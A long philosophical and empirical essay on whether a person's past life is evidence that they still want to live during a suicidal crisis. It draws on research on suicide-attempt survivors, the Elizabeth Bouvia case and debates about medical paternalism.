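People may also stay alive because they are afraid to die, so a long life may not show that someone wanted to live. In a 1969 talk, published as *Choosing The Time To Die* (1970), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater said that people put off death even when life has become almost wholly disagreeable. The causes he listed included the remains of Christian tradition, fear of the unknown and fear of the process of dying.

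Fear may keep a man alive, but it doesn't explain why he learns Italian or drives two hours to see a friend. An observer also shouldn't attribute someone's survival to fear without separate evidence that they are afraid.

Duty is different, because a father who says he goes on only for his children does prefer living to dying, though for their sake and not his own. He might lose that reason if they no longer needed him, so his relatives would be wrong to assume that his preference must last. But few parents stop caring about their children after the children leave home, and his children would probably still want him alive.

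### Projects that need a future

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that bear on whether to go on living from those that don't. People want many things only on the assumption that they will be alive. For example, a woman wants to be free of toothache next year if she is still alive then. Williams called a desire categorical if it does not depend on that assumption. A categorical desire, such as wanting to teach her grandson to swim, gives her a reason to stay alive.

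Williams was explaining why death is usually a misfortune and why living for ever might not be a blessing, not arguing that anybody should stop a person from dying. Treating someone's categorical desires as evidence that she still wants to live is therefore another reconstruction. It improves on the argument from conduct, though, because she may still have those desires during a crisis.

The distinction also shows that some of the evidence families cite is weak. A pension plan or a dental appointment shows what she wants if she is alive, and the new kitchen may show no more than that. Her promise to the grandson is much better evidence.

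The University of Maryland lecture notes *Matters of life and death* point out that projects can give people reason to live even when they get little satisfaction from their days. Suppose a woman in constant pain is translating a novel. On any given afternoon, she would rather be unconscious. It doesn't follow that she would choose this for every afternoon from now on, because then she would never finish the translation. Similarly, a man who says he would rather be asleep than feel as he does now has not said that he would rather be dead.

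Illness can also make someone want to die by giving her a false belief, even though she still cares about the same things. In *Rethinking Suicidality in the Context of Suicide-Affirmative Healthcare*, Michele Merritt (2025) describes developing postpartum psychosis after her first child was born in 2016. She wanted her son to grow up happy and became convinced that he would do so only without her. Her partner gently urged her to seek emergency care, and she agreed. Her psychiatrist did not shame her and supported her in making her own decisions, and she came through the crisis. Anyone who inferred from her love for her son that she had a strong reason to live would have been right, even though she thought at the time that this love gave her a reason to die.

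A person can also lose all her projects. The philosophers Pilpel and Amsel imagine a healthy, accomplished middle-aged woman, with no mental disorder, who decides to die after philosophical texts persuade her that life is meaningless. They use her to argue that a suicide can meet demanding conditions for rationality and still be unacceptable. Cholbi (2012), in *What is Wrong with "What is Wrong with Rational Suicide"*, denies that the example undermines attempts to base the permissibility of suicide on its rationality.

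Her case also seems to be a counterexample to the family's argument, since her record suggests that she wants to live. But her friends could not stipulate, as Pilpel and Amsel can, that she has no hidden depression, and they would have good reason to suspect that something else was wrong. Even if they were mistaken, someone persuaded by an argument can change her mind again when she hears a better one.

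### Brandt on tomorrow's preferences

The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), looks at the person's future instead of her past. He describes someone considering suicide as choosing between possible futures, some much shorter than others. The rational choice is the one she would make if she used the available information as well as possible and took all her desires into account, including those she doesn't have yet. Brandt writes that "the preferences of tomorrow are just as legitimately taken into account" as today's (quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on suicide).

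Parfit (1984) notes in *Rationality and Time* that even people who reject the idea that we should always do what is best for ourselves mostly agree that we should not care less about our distant future merely because it is distant.

Depression makes Brandt's test hard to apply to oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide*, he thought depression could "primitivize one's intellectual processes", so that people misjudge probabilities and focus on present suffering while neglecting possible future goods. If a depressed woman feels certain that she will never enjoy anything again, her depression is a good reason to distrust that prediction. Brandt also thought that many people who kill themselves after losing money or status are being shortsighted, even when their reasons seem rational.

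On this version of the argument, her past matters because it helps to predict what she will want. If she has been this low twice before and came to enjoy her life again both times, she may well do so a third time. The Maryland notes describe Suzie, who wants to die because her husband is dying. Suzie has intense but temporary enthusiasms, and people who know her can tell that she would soon get over his death. Her past shows how quickly her feelings change, which would also make it risky to rely on any one thing she used to want.

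Suzie might reply that she doesn't care what she will want next year. The notes compare her with a smoker who cares neither about lung cancer nor about his future wishes. If being rational means pursuing the goals one has now, what he will want later can't make him irrational. Brandt thinks later desires count anyway. A simpler answer, which doesn't depend on any theory of rationality, is that people in despair usually have false beliefs about their future. Suzie, for example, wrongly believes that she will always be miserable.

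Other people may be wrong about her future too. Velleman thinks a person is usually the best judge of how much continuing to live is worth to them, though not an infallible one. But he also describes how people who come to hate themselves stop caring about their own welfare because they feel they don't matter. Someone in that state who says she wants to die may not be judging whether her life would be good for her. So her friends can doubt that she wants to die on the whole without claiming to know better than she does how her life feels.

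Brandt's principle favours living when there is good reason to expect that someone who wants to die now will feel differently later, as there often is with depression. If her future preferences would be the same as her present ones, counting them would not change the answer. Brandt thought a decision to die could be rational, for example for some people with a terminal illness, though he pointed out that few of them kill themselves.

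### A calculation with made-up numbers

The strength of the family's argument depends heavily on what they know about her. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 people whose lives so far resemble hers, or 2%, have a settled wish to die. Suppose also that in a given year, 5% of those 200 reach a crisis in which they choose to die, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,800. Such a choice is then ten times as likely among people with a settled wish to die as among the others.

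On these figures, 10 people with a settled wish make the choice, and so do 49 people without one. If the family knows only that she is one of these 59, the chance that her wish is settled is 10/59, or about 17%. The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the choice is given a settled wish. Here the odds afterwards are (0.02/0.98) × 10, or about 0.2, which is again 17%.

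Now suppose she has a different history, and 20% of people with that history have a settled wish to die. Of 10,000 such people, 100 with a settled wish and 40 without one make the choice, so the chance that hers is settled is 100/140, or about 71%. Her choice and the likelihood ratio are the same as before. With a ratio of ten, a settled wish is the more likely explanation whenever more than one in eleven people with her history (about 9%) have one.

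The ratio also depends on the circumstances of the choice. If she makes it a few hours after a break-up, the ratio might be only 2, because people without any settled wish also despair at such moments. That raises a starting estimate of 2% to about 4%. If she has asked calmly and consistently for a year, the ratio might be 50, which raises the same 2% to about 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only some suicidal people plan extensively, that the final decision is often impulsive, and that the impulse often passes by itself.

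Nobody knows the true figures for any particular person. The calculation's division of people into two groups is also too simple, because someone without a settled wish to die may not have a settled wish to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that suicidal people are often ambivalent and may hope that others will intervene. A result of 17% therefore supports the claim that she probably has no settled wish to die, which is weaker than the family's conclusion that she still prefers to live.

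The blog post's assumption that nobody really wants to die sets the starting probability that she does at zero, and nothing she says or does can then raise it. Doctors come close to the same assumption if they treat the wish to die as sufficient proof of depression, and then discount the wish because she is depressed. They need other signs of depression, such as changes in her sleep, appetite and concentration.

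### Histories that are mixed or hidden

In *Medically enabled suicides*, Cholbi describes R., a woman in her late forties who has been suicidal for nearly all her adult life. Doctors diagnosed manic depression in her early twenties, and she has since had many treatments, two stays in hospital and three suicide attempts. Wanting to die is not out of character for R., so an argument that relies on her past has to start from a higher probability that she really wants to die.

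But R. has also spent about twenty-five years in treatment, and the family's argument treats seeking care as evidence of a preference for living. Her wish to die "ebbs and flows", and a wish that has done so for decades may be long-standing without being settled. Her past is evidence of a lasting conflict, so it would be a mistake to cite only the parts that support one side.

Merritt has had suicidal thoughts since she was a teenager, and still has at least passing ones on most days. She is also a mother and an athlete, and when she wrote her article she had not been actively suicidal for many years. She draws on the scholar Alexandre Baril, who criticises the assumptions that everyone wants to live and that a wish to die must be a defect to remove. This is a fair objection to premise 2 if people take the premise to be true of everyone. It doesn't show that the premise is false of most people,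 and Merritt's own life suggests that frequent thoughts of dying are poor evidence of a settled wish to die.

Merritt also explains why families may know less than they think. After she recovered, she published a frank account of her illness to help other new parents, and shared it with a small group that included her sister-in-law. Two days later, child protection officials began a 45-day investigation, which found that she posed no threat. Merritt argues that people learn from reactions like this to keep quiet. If so, some people have learned to hide suicidal thoughts, and a record with no sign of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Relatives who listen calmly are more likely to find out what is going on.

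A stranger, such as Mill's passer-by, knows even less and can reasonably start from the small share of people who have a settled wish to die. Clinicians can ask about a patient's history, but their methods for assessing suicide risk miss many people in danger and flag many who are not. A stranger's best reason for stepping in may be that death is permanent and a delay usually isn't, which has little to do with the person's past.

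### Elizabeth Bouvia

In September 1983, Elizabeth Bouvia admitted herself to the psychiatric service of a public hospital in Riverside, California, as a suicidal patient. She was twenty-six, had cerebral palsy, and had almost no movement left. She wanted the hospital to look after her while she died, and she asked a court to stop the staff from discharging her or keeping her alive by force.

The judge found her rational and fully competent, and thought her incurable disability, not any recent experience, had led to her decision. He still allowed the hospital to keep her alive, because she was not terminally ill and because helping her die would affect staff, other patients and other disabled people.

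Bursztajn and colleagues read her history differently. Within a year, Bouvia's marriage had ended, and she had lost her hope of having children and her belief in a career. They thought she was probably depressed, and they saw ambivalence in her decision to take her request to a psychiatric ward, where the staff's job was to prevent suicide.

Her earlier life gives their reading some support. They report that she had pursued useful work and enjoyment energetically, and with some success, for as long as she could. Cerebral palsy begins at or around birth, so having it cannot by itself explain why she wanted to die in 1983 and not in 1980, whereas her losses were new. But she could also do less than before, so the judge was not obviously wrong to think her disability mattered.

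A severe disability does not, however, make a settled wish to die likely. Bursztajn and colleagues point out that virtually everyone with a severe physical illness chooses to live. Someone who knows only that Bouvia was disabled therefore has little reason to replace the 2% in the calculation with the 20%. People who find her wish easy to understand may be imagining how they would feel in her place, which is poor evidence of how disabled people feel.

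They also describe a man of fifty-five who became suicidal after doctors told him he had advanced cancer and at most a year to live. A court found him incompetent, and doctors treated his depression against his wishes. He was still dying and in considerable physical discomfort, but over the following year he thanked his psychiatrist for relieving his anguish. His case shows that a person can have a terrible illness and want to die mainly because of something treatable, but a single case chosen to illustrate their view cannot show how common this is.

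Bouvia left Riverside in April 1984. Later that month, while talking with Barbara Bradley, a psychiatric technician who had befriended her there, she decided to live. "I want to get better," she said, according to a newspaper report. Seven months had passed since her admission. The hospital's chief of psychiatry had refused to consider her request for at least six months, and untreated depression usually lasts six to eight months, according to the figures Bursztajn and colleagues used. They concluded that her depression had lifted, though they accepted that she might change her mind again.

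That may be right, but Bradley had also urged Bouvia to move in with her and her husband and to try new treatments for her suffering. Bouvia had rejected the life she thought was open to her in 1983. A life with friends and a home was a different option, so accepting it doesn't prove that she had wanted to live all along. She may have wanted to live only if someone would help her, and the people arguing over her competence could have found out by asking what help would make a difference.

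In 1986 Bouvia went back to court, and a California appeals court ruled that she could refuse treatment that another hospital was giving her against her will. She was still alive more than a decade later.

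## How lasting the wish to die is among people in crisis

Elizabeth Bouvia asked a hospital to look after her while she died, and seven months later she decided to live. Her case alone can't show how common such a change is. Researchers have traced people for years after a suicide attempt, asked survivors how they feel about being alive, and had people rate their suicidal thoughts many times a day. Others have studied the will to live in people who are dying. No study measures a settled preference directly, so each kind of evidence needs some interpretation.

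### Following people for years

In 1978 the American researcher Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from attempting suicide between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

This shows only that few of those who were stopped went on to kill themselves, though people often cite it as proof that suicidal people don't really want to die. Some may have been glad to be alive within the week, while others may have wanted to die for years, as Cholbi's patient R. did, and stayed alive out of fear or for their children's sake. Those who were stopped may also have been more hesitant than those who died, whom researchers can't interview to compare.

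Later reviews give similar figures. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) combined 177 papers on people who sought medical care after harming themselves, and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year, 3.9% within five years and 4.2% within ten. Some of these people had not been trying to die, which probably lowers the figures. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) covered only suicide attempts, in 41 studies, and estimated 2.8%, 5.6% and 7.4% over the same periods.

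More than nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not die by suicide in the next ten years, but their risk is still far above normal. Carroll and colleagues cite a suicide rate of up to 100 times that of the general population among people who have harmed themselves. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year follow-up, found that suicides continued to accumulate throughout that period.

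Suominen, Isometsä and colleagues (2004) interviewed 224 people in four Finnish cities who had attempted suicide in 1990. Twelve years later, 8% had died by suicide and another 14% from other causes. The only statistically significant predictor of suicide was how strongly the person had intended to die at the time of the attempt. This counts against the view that a suicidal choice is always a passing impulse, since an impulse should do little to predict what happens years later. But strong intent may also be a sign of severe illness, so the finding doesn't prove that the wish was settled.

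The wish to die can return without leading to death, so repeated attempts are in some ways better evidence than deaths of how lasting it is. Carroll and colleagues estimated that 16.3% of people who had harmed themselves did so again, without dying, within a year, and 22.4% within five years. The one-year figure was 13.7% in studies that counted hospital admissions and 21.9% in those that asked patients, so official records miss many episodes.

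*Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (2026) followed young people after their first hospital treatment for self-harm. Within a year, 8.33% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. Nearly half of those who harmed themselves again that year did so in the first month, which suggests that for some, the crisis continues after they leave hospital.

Many people in these studies received treatment or help from their families, so the studies can't show how long a wish to die lasts without help. Anyone deciding whether to stop a person from attempting suicide may not need to know that, since stopping someone usually leads to help. But if a year of good care changes what a woman wants, her survival is weak evidence that she wanted to live all along.

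### How survivors feel about surviving

*Suicide Attempters’ Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques, Brown and colleagues, 2005) draws on interviews with 393 people admitted to a Philadelphia hospital after suicide attempts in the early 1970s. Clinicians usually interviewed them within a day or two of admission. About 36% were glad to be alive, 43% were ambivalent and 22% wished they had died.

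Researchers then followed them for five to ten years. Of the 85 people who wished they had died, eight (9.4%) later killed themselves, compared with 12 (3.9%) of the other 308. The risk was about two and a half times as high among those who regretted surviving, but with only twenty deaths, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over one to about six.

Most survivors were not simply grateful, at least in the first days. Of the 85 who said they wished they had died, 77 had not died by suicide when the follow-up ended, so even an explicit wish to have died was a poor guide to what someone would do later. Relief was not a reliable guide either, because most of those who eventually killed themselves had earlier been glad or ambivalent.

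More recent work also finds much ambivalence. *Ambivalence model of suicidality*, a 2024 paper on treatment, reports that 14% to 22% of survivors regret having survived. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026), ten of 15 survivors were still ambivalent, and three were disappointed and still wanted to die. One mother was relieved that her children would not grow up without her, but felt guiltier towards them than before. Fifteen people are too few to estimate how common such feelings are, but her answer shows why asking survivors to choose between "glad" and "sorry" can miss most of what they feel.

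Some people resent the person who saved them. *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt* (2026) draws on interviews with people whom others had stopped and on internet forum posts by such people. Some forum users asked what right anyone had to intervene. One person described police who told them they were not a waste of time and then arrested them for being a public nuisance, which confirmed their low opinion of themselves. Others became more determined to die. Bad treatment seems to have contributed to some of this resentment, so it is partly a reaction to how people intervened.

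Gratitude is also hard to interpret. A patient may tell a psychiatrist that she is glad to be alive because she means it, because her parents are in the corridor, or because she wants to go home. Merritt's experience with child protection officials suggests another reason people might say something reassuring. Interviewing people years later reduces some of these pressures, but only those who are still alive and willing to talk can take part, and treatment may have changed what they value.

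Sincere gratitude also doesn't show what someone wanted at the time. A man may badly want to catch a flight and later be delighted that it was cancelled, because he met his wife in the departure lounge. Someone who is glad ten years later that a stranger stopped her from killing herself has good reason to thank the stranger, but her gratitude doesn't show whether the stranger acted on a preference she already had or gave her time to form a new one.

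### Ratings taken hour by hour

Follow-up studies and interviews can miss changes that happen within a day. Smartphones let researchers ask people how suicidal they feel at that moment. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, did this over 28 days with 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, and with 36 psychiatric inpatients, whose stays averaged ten days. In both groups, more than a quarter of ratings differed from the one a few hours earlier by at least one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores spread. Almost all participants had at least one change that large.

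Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, collected 20,255 ratings over 42 days from 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Periods of raised suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent to act faded faster than the desire to die. A person's current intent predicted their later intent for two or three hours, whereas their desire predicted later desire for about twenty hours.

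Estimates of how long the wish to die lasts depend heavily on how often researchers ask. Surveys several hours apart suggested that a period of severe desire to die lasted 9.5 hours, but surveys ten minutes apart suggested 1.4 hours. If a woman gives a high rating at noon and another at six, an analyst may treat the afternoon as one long episode, even if she felt much better at three.

Suicidal thoughts can come back after a short episode. The median person in this study had experienced them on 1,825 days of their life, the equivalent of five years. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023) report in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* that a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them two years later. They also note that most studies with daily ratings run for only one to four weeks, too short to show whether someone's usual level of suicidal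 thoughts is falling.

That usual level differs a lot from person to person. In *I'd Rather Be Alone* (2025), participants repeatedly rated their wish to live, wish to die and wish to die by suicide. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in the combined score, and changes within each person, together with measurement error, accounted for the other 31%. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* (2026), a study of 30 people, found that differences between people accounted for about 75% of the variation in both the desire to die and the desire to live.

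Suppose Anna usually rates her desire to die at 1 out of 10, but one evening it jumps to 8. Ben's rating has moved between 5 and 8 for months. At nine o'clock that evening they both say 8, and nobody could tell from that answer alone how they differ. By midnight Anna's rating will probably be back near 1, while Ben's may have fallen to 5. Study averages describe neither of them well and can obscure people like Ben, whose wish to die persists.

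Even Ben's fall to 5 doesn't show that he now prefers to live, because the ratings measure how strong a desire feels, not which option a person prefers. People's hunger rises and falls all day without changing whether they would rather eat than starve. It therefore helps that some researchers also ask about the wish to live. *The Internal Struggle* (2005), which followed patients for a median of ten years, compared the two wishes and found that the balance between them predicted suicide. A person can feel both strongly, so a friend who hears about the wish to die also needs to know about the wish to live.

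Brandt worried that people in despair misjudge their future. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) asked 94 adults every evening to predict how suicidal they would feel the next day. They overestimated their desire to kill themselves on 37.3% of days, underestimated it on 27.3%, and were exactly right on the rest. The errors leaned towards pessimism, which supports Brandt a little, but they were small on average. Nobody asked the participants about next year, when hopelessness would probably mislead them most.

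All these studies rely on volunteers who answer their phones. Kleiman and colleagues sent each participant in their first study four prompts a day and received about two and a half answers. If people ignore their phones when they feel worst, the ratings will miss some of the most dangerous hours.

### The will to live in terminal illness

Even among people with a terminal illness, whose circumstances will not improve much, the will to live can fluctuate widely. In the best-known study of this, published in 1999, the psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Each patient's largest change within any twelve hours averaged about 33 points, and within thirty days it averaged 68. Typical changes were smaller, but swings this large make it risky to judge a dying patient's wishes from a single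 conversation.

Interviews help explain why the wish to die comes and goes. *Wishes to die at the end of life* (2019) found that cancer patients often began to think about dying, and sometimes to want it, at turning points such as a diagnosis, a relapse or a move into palliative care. In *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die* (2024), the wish could disappear when a patient's situation improved and come back when the same troubles returned. One man told his wife that it was not worth going on living if his strong, almost constant pain did not go away.

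His wish to die might rise and fall with the pain for months, and someone charting his ratings would call it unstable. But what he told his wife is a conditional preference, and he could hold it quite steadily. A doctor would respect it better by treating the pain than by waiting for his mood to change. If the pain can't be controlled, an occasional good day is not evidence that he has changed his mind.

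Other people want to live and to die at the same time. In *Exploring the underlying structural mechanisms and whole-person perspectives* (2026), people describing their patients with terminal cancer reported that some who wished for an earlier death also spoke of wanting to live. In *I live my own life* (2026), nursing-home residents with an average age of 88 rated both wishes. Residents with a stronger will to live usually had a weaker wish to die, but 11 of 117 rated both moderate to high.

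*Understanding death wishes in later life* (2026), a research review, describes some older people whose wish to die persists and others who give reasons for it without being clinically depressed. They may be a minority, but the large swings in other people's ratings are not evidence that these people's wish to die will pass.

### A short delay and a long detention

These findings are good reason for a short delay when someone seems about to act. The most intense periods often pass within hours, many people are ambivalent, and most who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. If the person's wish to die passes, a delay may save decades of life. If it lasts, the delay causes some distress and takes a few days, and they can still explain what they want to someone who is listening. A few hours are also enough to call a friend, see a doctor or reach a crisis line such as 988 or Samaritans.

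The right length for the delay is less clear. Three hours might be enough for Anna's evening to pass, but her friends would learn little about Ben in that time. A student in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* (2025) said that their attempts tended to follow months of build-up. For someone like that, a delay is useful mainly for what happens during it, such as treatment for depression or help with whatever has become unbearable.

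The same evidence doesn't justify holding people for months. Most people in the follow-up studies went home, so their low death rates can't show that keeping them in hospital would have been better. A few months also wouldn't cover the period of risk. In *The Internal Struggle*, those who died by suicide did so an average of four years after their first interview, with a range of two weeks to twelve years.

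By Demesmaeker and colleagues' figures, if a hospital held 1,000 people for five years after a suicide attempt, about 944 of them would not have died by suicide in that time even if released. The hospital could not easily identify the other 56. Ryberg (2026) studied people after they left psychiatric hospital and found that nothing measured at the start predicted how their suicidal thoughts would develop. Doctors who want to keep someone beyond the first few days need evidence about how that person is now, because most crises pass and this one may already have passed.

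## What would justify acting against a current choice

Most suicidal crises pass, which is a good reason to delay someone for a few hours. It is harder to know what to do when a person who seems to have decision-making capacity keeps refusing treatment that would save his life.

Tarasenko-Struc's *Do Suicide Attempters Have a Right Not to Stabilized in an Emergency?* describes B, a retired bricklayer of seventy-five who lives alone and has no surviving family or friends. He enjoyed restoring furniture until glaucoma and arthritis made it impossible. He became severely depressed and attempted suicide. A neighbour found him and called an ambulance. In hospital he is alert and calmly refuses the surgery he needs, saying he has no one and nothing to live for. The emergency team believes he has capacity. American emergency departments would normally treat him anyway. Philosophers have offered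 several justifications for doing so, which use his past in very different ways.

### Whether the choice is voluntary enough

Joel Feinberg thought that others may stop someone from harming himself only if his choice is not "voluntary enough". Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that coercion, a mistake about an important fact, strong emotion, faulty reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary, and that a choice must be more voluntary when the harm is larger or more permanent. For example, a slightly drunk man's choice to order another pudding may be voluntary enough, while his choice to sell his house may not be.

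Death is permanent, so B's refusal has to meet a very high standard. Depression may have distorted his thinking, and he may not know what doctors could do for his eyes and hands. Feinberg's test therefore supports treating him until somebody can find out whether either is true. Emergency clinicians rarely have time to find out first. Tarasenko-Struc points out that they often lack confidence and skill in assessing capacity, and that a patient may die during the assessment.

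B's past matters here only as evidence of whether the current choice is fully voluntary. A fully voluntary choice is supposed to reflect a person's stable values, so an out-of-character choice is a reason to check whether it is voluntary. But Arneson notes that people sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values. Someone who races his car along a foggy road on impulse may also be acting entirely in character, even if his choice isn't fully voluntary.

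Suppose B has the surgery, learns what help is available, and weeks later calmly refuses further life-saving treatment. Feinberg would respect that refusal if it is voluntary enough, however bad the result. A doctor who keeps raising the standard for voluntariness until no depressed patient can meet it is in effect practising hard paternalism.

### Stable projects and the persisting self

In *Paternalism* (1983), John Kleinig appeals to a person's integrity. People have lasting projects that are central to their lives and impulses that matter much less to them. Kleinig argues that if such an impulse endangers a central project, stopping the person does not violate their integrity and may help preserve it. People can act on these impulses voluntarily, so his argument permits more interference than Feinberg's. Pope lists him among writers whom others have identified as hard paternalists.

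Kleinig gives great weight to the past, because the projects a person has kept up show which ones are central. If a severely depressed woman of forty refuses treatment for a dangerous infection but still cares about her two children and the long novel she has spent ten years translating, Kleinig's argument supports treating her. It helps B's doctors much less, because arthritis and failing sight had already ended his main project, and surgery would not restore it.

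Edwards (2010) argues in *Beyond Mental Competence* that the liberal case against psychiatric paternalism assumes a self that persists over time, made up of a person's goals and values. Mental illness can stop people living by those goals if it makes them incompetent. It can also change the goals themselves without impairing the ability to pursue them. Edwards thinks intervention can be justified in either case.

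On this view, B's past helps determine which goals his doctors should serve. If he had adjusted to his arthritis and was content until he became depressed, his wish to die looks like something the depression imposed on him. If he lost interest in living because he could no longer work and had nobody left, it is much less clear that depression replaced his goals.

Edwards also needs to explain which changes count as impositions. If a lawyer gives up her career after a brain haemorrhage because she now thinks money is unimportant, the illness may have changed her goals, but nobody would be justified in making her return to work. *Mental competence and the question of beneficent intervention* concludes that the arguments for overriding a competent person's wishes fail. It leaves open whether understanding and appreciation are enough for competence, and *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy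 in Medical Ethics* (2017) argues that competence also requires authenticity.

Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, shows why authenticity is hard to test. Many people with anorexia freely decided to lose weight before they became ill, and still endorse that aim after much reflection. As the desire takes over, they revise their other desires to fit it. Some patients, faced with the conflict between losing weight and staying alive, give up the wish to live. Gough calls this "tyrannical coherence". The desire to lose weight fits everything else the patient now wants and predates the disorder, so looking at her past would not reveal the problem.

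He proposes that people decide autonomously only if they can resist the influence of any given emotion or desire on the decision. The question is then whether B could set his hopelessness aside long enough to consider an offer of help. That is a better question than whether he is acting in character, though a doctor could hardly answer it in an emergency.

### Serving only the ends a person has now

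Cholbi would give B's past no authority. His "Kantian paternalism" permits interfering with someone only if doing so has a reasonable chance of preventing her from acting on distorted reasoning in a way that frustrates her current ends. The view is neutral about what those ends are, so it protects a person who lives to count blades of grass as much as one who lives to save rainforests.

Cholbi distinguishes distorted reasoning from ordinary mistakes. Someone with a sound mind and all the facts may still choose a poor way of getting what she wants. Cholbi would not interfere, because people make such mistakes so often that preventing them would leave little room for autonomy. He thinks other people may intervene when a mental disorder or similar defect distorts her reasoning. He admits that some cases, including weakness of will, are hard to classify.

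Depression often distorts reasoning, as Brandt argued. Cholbi cites estimates that 70% to 95% of suicidal people have a mental illness. He warns that these estimates are partly circular, because doctors use suicidal thoughts as a sign when diagnosing some of these illnesses. He still concludes that others may generally intervene, unless there is evidence that a particular person's reasoning is sound. If her reasoning is sound, he would respect her preference for death even if her condition were treatable.

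B's doctors would therefore ask what he wants now. If he wants company and something useful to do, but depression has convinced him that he will never have either, treatment serves goals he already has.

But when B says he has nothing to live for, he may mean that he no longer wants anything. Cholbi calls this suicidal nihilism. His example is Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in 1793 that "Nothing attracts me" and that her life would get neither better nor worse. Unlike a pessimist, who has goals but believes they are out of reach, von Herbert seemed to have no goal except to shorten her life.

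This is a serious problem for Kantian paternalism, which justifies interference by the ends it serves. If doctors assumed that von Herbert valued being alive, they would be imposing a value she did not hold. Cholbi concludes that the only remaining reasons to intervene are non-paternalistic, such as a moral duty to go on living or other people's wish that she do so. He finds this puzzling, because people in her state may be among those who would benefit most from intervention.

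Edwards can answer that others should act for the goals the person had before the illness removed them, though Cholbi rejects this. Edwards's answer seems right when depression is the cause and treatment has a good chance of restoring the capacity to care about things. It would not justify forcing the old goals on someone who has recovered and wants something else. Doctors also cannot tell from one conversation whether B has no goals or has given up hope of achieving them.

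### Later and hypothetical consent

One possible justification is that B would agree to treatment if he were thinking clearly, or will be glad of it later. Cholbi names Gerald Dworkin and John Rawls as the best-known defenders of appeals to hypothetical consent. Dworkin compared limited paternalism to an insurance policy that rational people would take out against their own dangerous and irreversible decisions.

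B's past could help show what he would have agreed to. If he always accepted medical help when he needed it, he would probably have wanted doctors to treat him during a depression. But he never agreed to this, and we can't create his agreement by imagining it. Cholbi thinks that if a person would consent to treatment, she would do so because she has good reasons to accept it, and that those reasons, rather than her hypothetical consent, justify the treatment.

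Consent that a patient gives after treatment is real, but doctors have to act before they know whether the patient will give it, and many survivors are ambivalent. Tarasenko-Struc reports a proposal by Dieneke Hubbeling to permit treatment against a patient's will only initially, only when the threat is severe, and only if the patient agrees with it afterwards. A doctor can meet the first two conditions at the time of treatment, but can only predict whether the third will be met.

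For Feinberg, even a correct prediction that someone will later be grateful would not justify overriding their voluntary choice. In Arneson's example, young people voluntarily start smoking because it suits their self-image, though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. A ban would override that choice, and their gratitude at sixty would not make it soft paternalism. The interference may also cause the gratitude. A man whose parents forced him into a monastery at eighteen might thank them at forty because the monastery taught him to value that life.

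B's likely gratitude is therefore a reason to think that treatment would be good for him, but it does not give anyone permission to treat him against his current choice. Prior consent could give that permission, because it would have come from B himself.

### Treating a future self like another person

*The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) builds on Parfit's view that a person's connection with their future self is a matter of degree. Wilkinson imagines John, who in his twenties let dice decide whether to refuse resuscitation, and registered the refusal with his doctor. At fifty, long after giving up the dice, he collapses at a party. If his husband rolled dice and told the guests not to call an ambulance, they would be right to ignore him. Wilkinson thinks the young John is so distant from John at fifty that his decision should have less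 authority too.

Wilkinson first considers a principle that people should be prevented from doing to such distant future selves whatever it would be wrong to do to others. He then narrows it with the example of Cain, who refuses to donate part of his liver to his dying brother Abel. Perhaps Cain ought to help, but nobody would be justified in operating on him by force. Wilkinson's final principle is that others should prevent a person from doing to a distant future self only what they could justifiably prevent him from doing to somebody else.

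This principle doesn't justify operating on B. Doctors would not force major surgery on one person to save another, and the man who would die tonight is closely connected to the man refusing treatment. A recovered B might be very different in five years, but if B dies now, that later self will never exist, so on this account nobody has harmed him. Wilkinson accepts the odd result that his view may permit a choice that kills a patient while opposing one that leaves the patient alive but damaged. He uses the past mainly to explain why old decisions can expire, whereas Kleinig and Edwards give weight to what has lasted.

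### Arneson's hard paternalism

Arneson thinks that others may sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice. His example is Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult", who wants to die after a disappointment such as losing a job or a partner, or seeing someone else adopt a rabbit he had hoped to take home. Tom isn't mentally ill, and he knows that he will get over it. Arneson concludes that if Feinberg's test protects Tom's choice, something is wrong with the test.

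Arneson accepts that people have an important interest in running their own lives, but he thinks it fanatical always to refuse a small interference with that interest when it could save something enormously valuable. Being alive is normally an opportunity to do something worthwhile, and he believes people have a duty not to throw it away. But this duty can disappear. He thinks a dying patient in severe pain that no drug can relieve, who can do little but crosswords, may reasonably choose to die.

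He also argues that a strict ban on paternalism is unfair because it favours people who are already doing well. People differ greatly in how well they make choices, through no fault of their own. Those who choose badly tend to have worse lives, and they would gain most from sensible paternalism.

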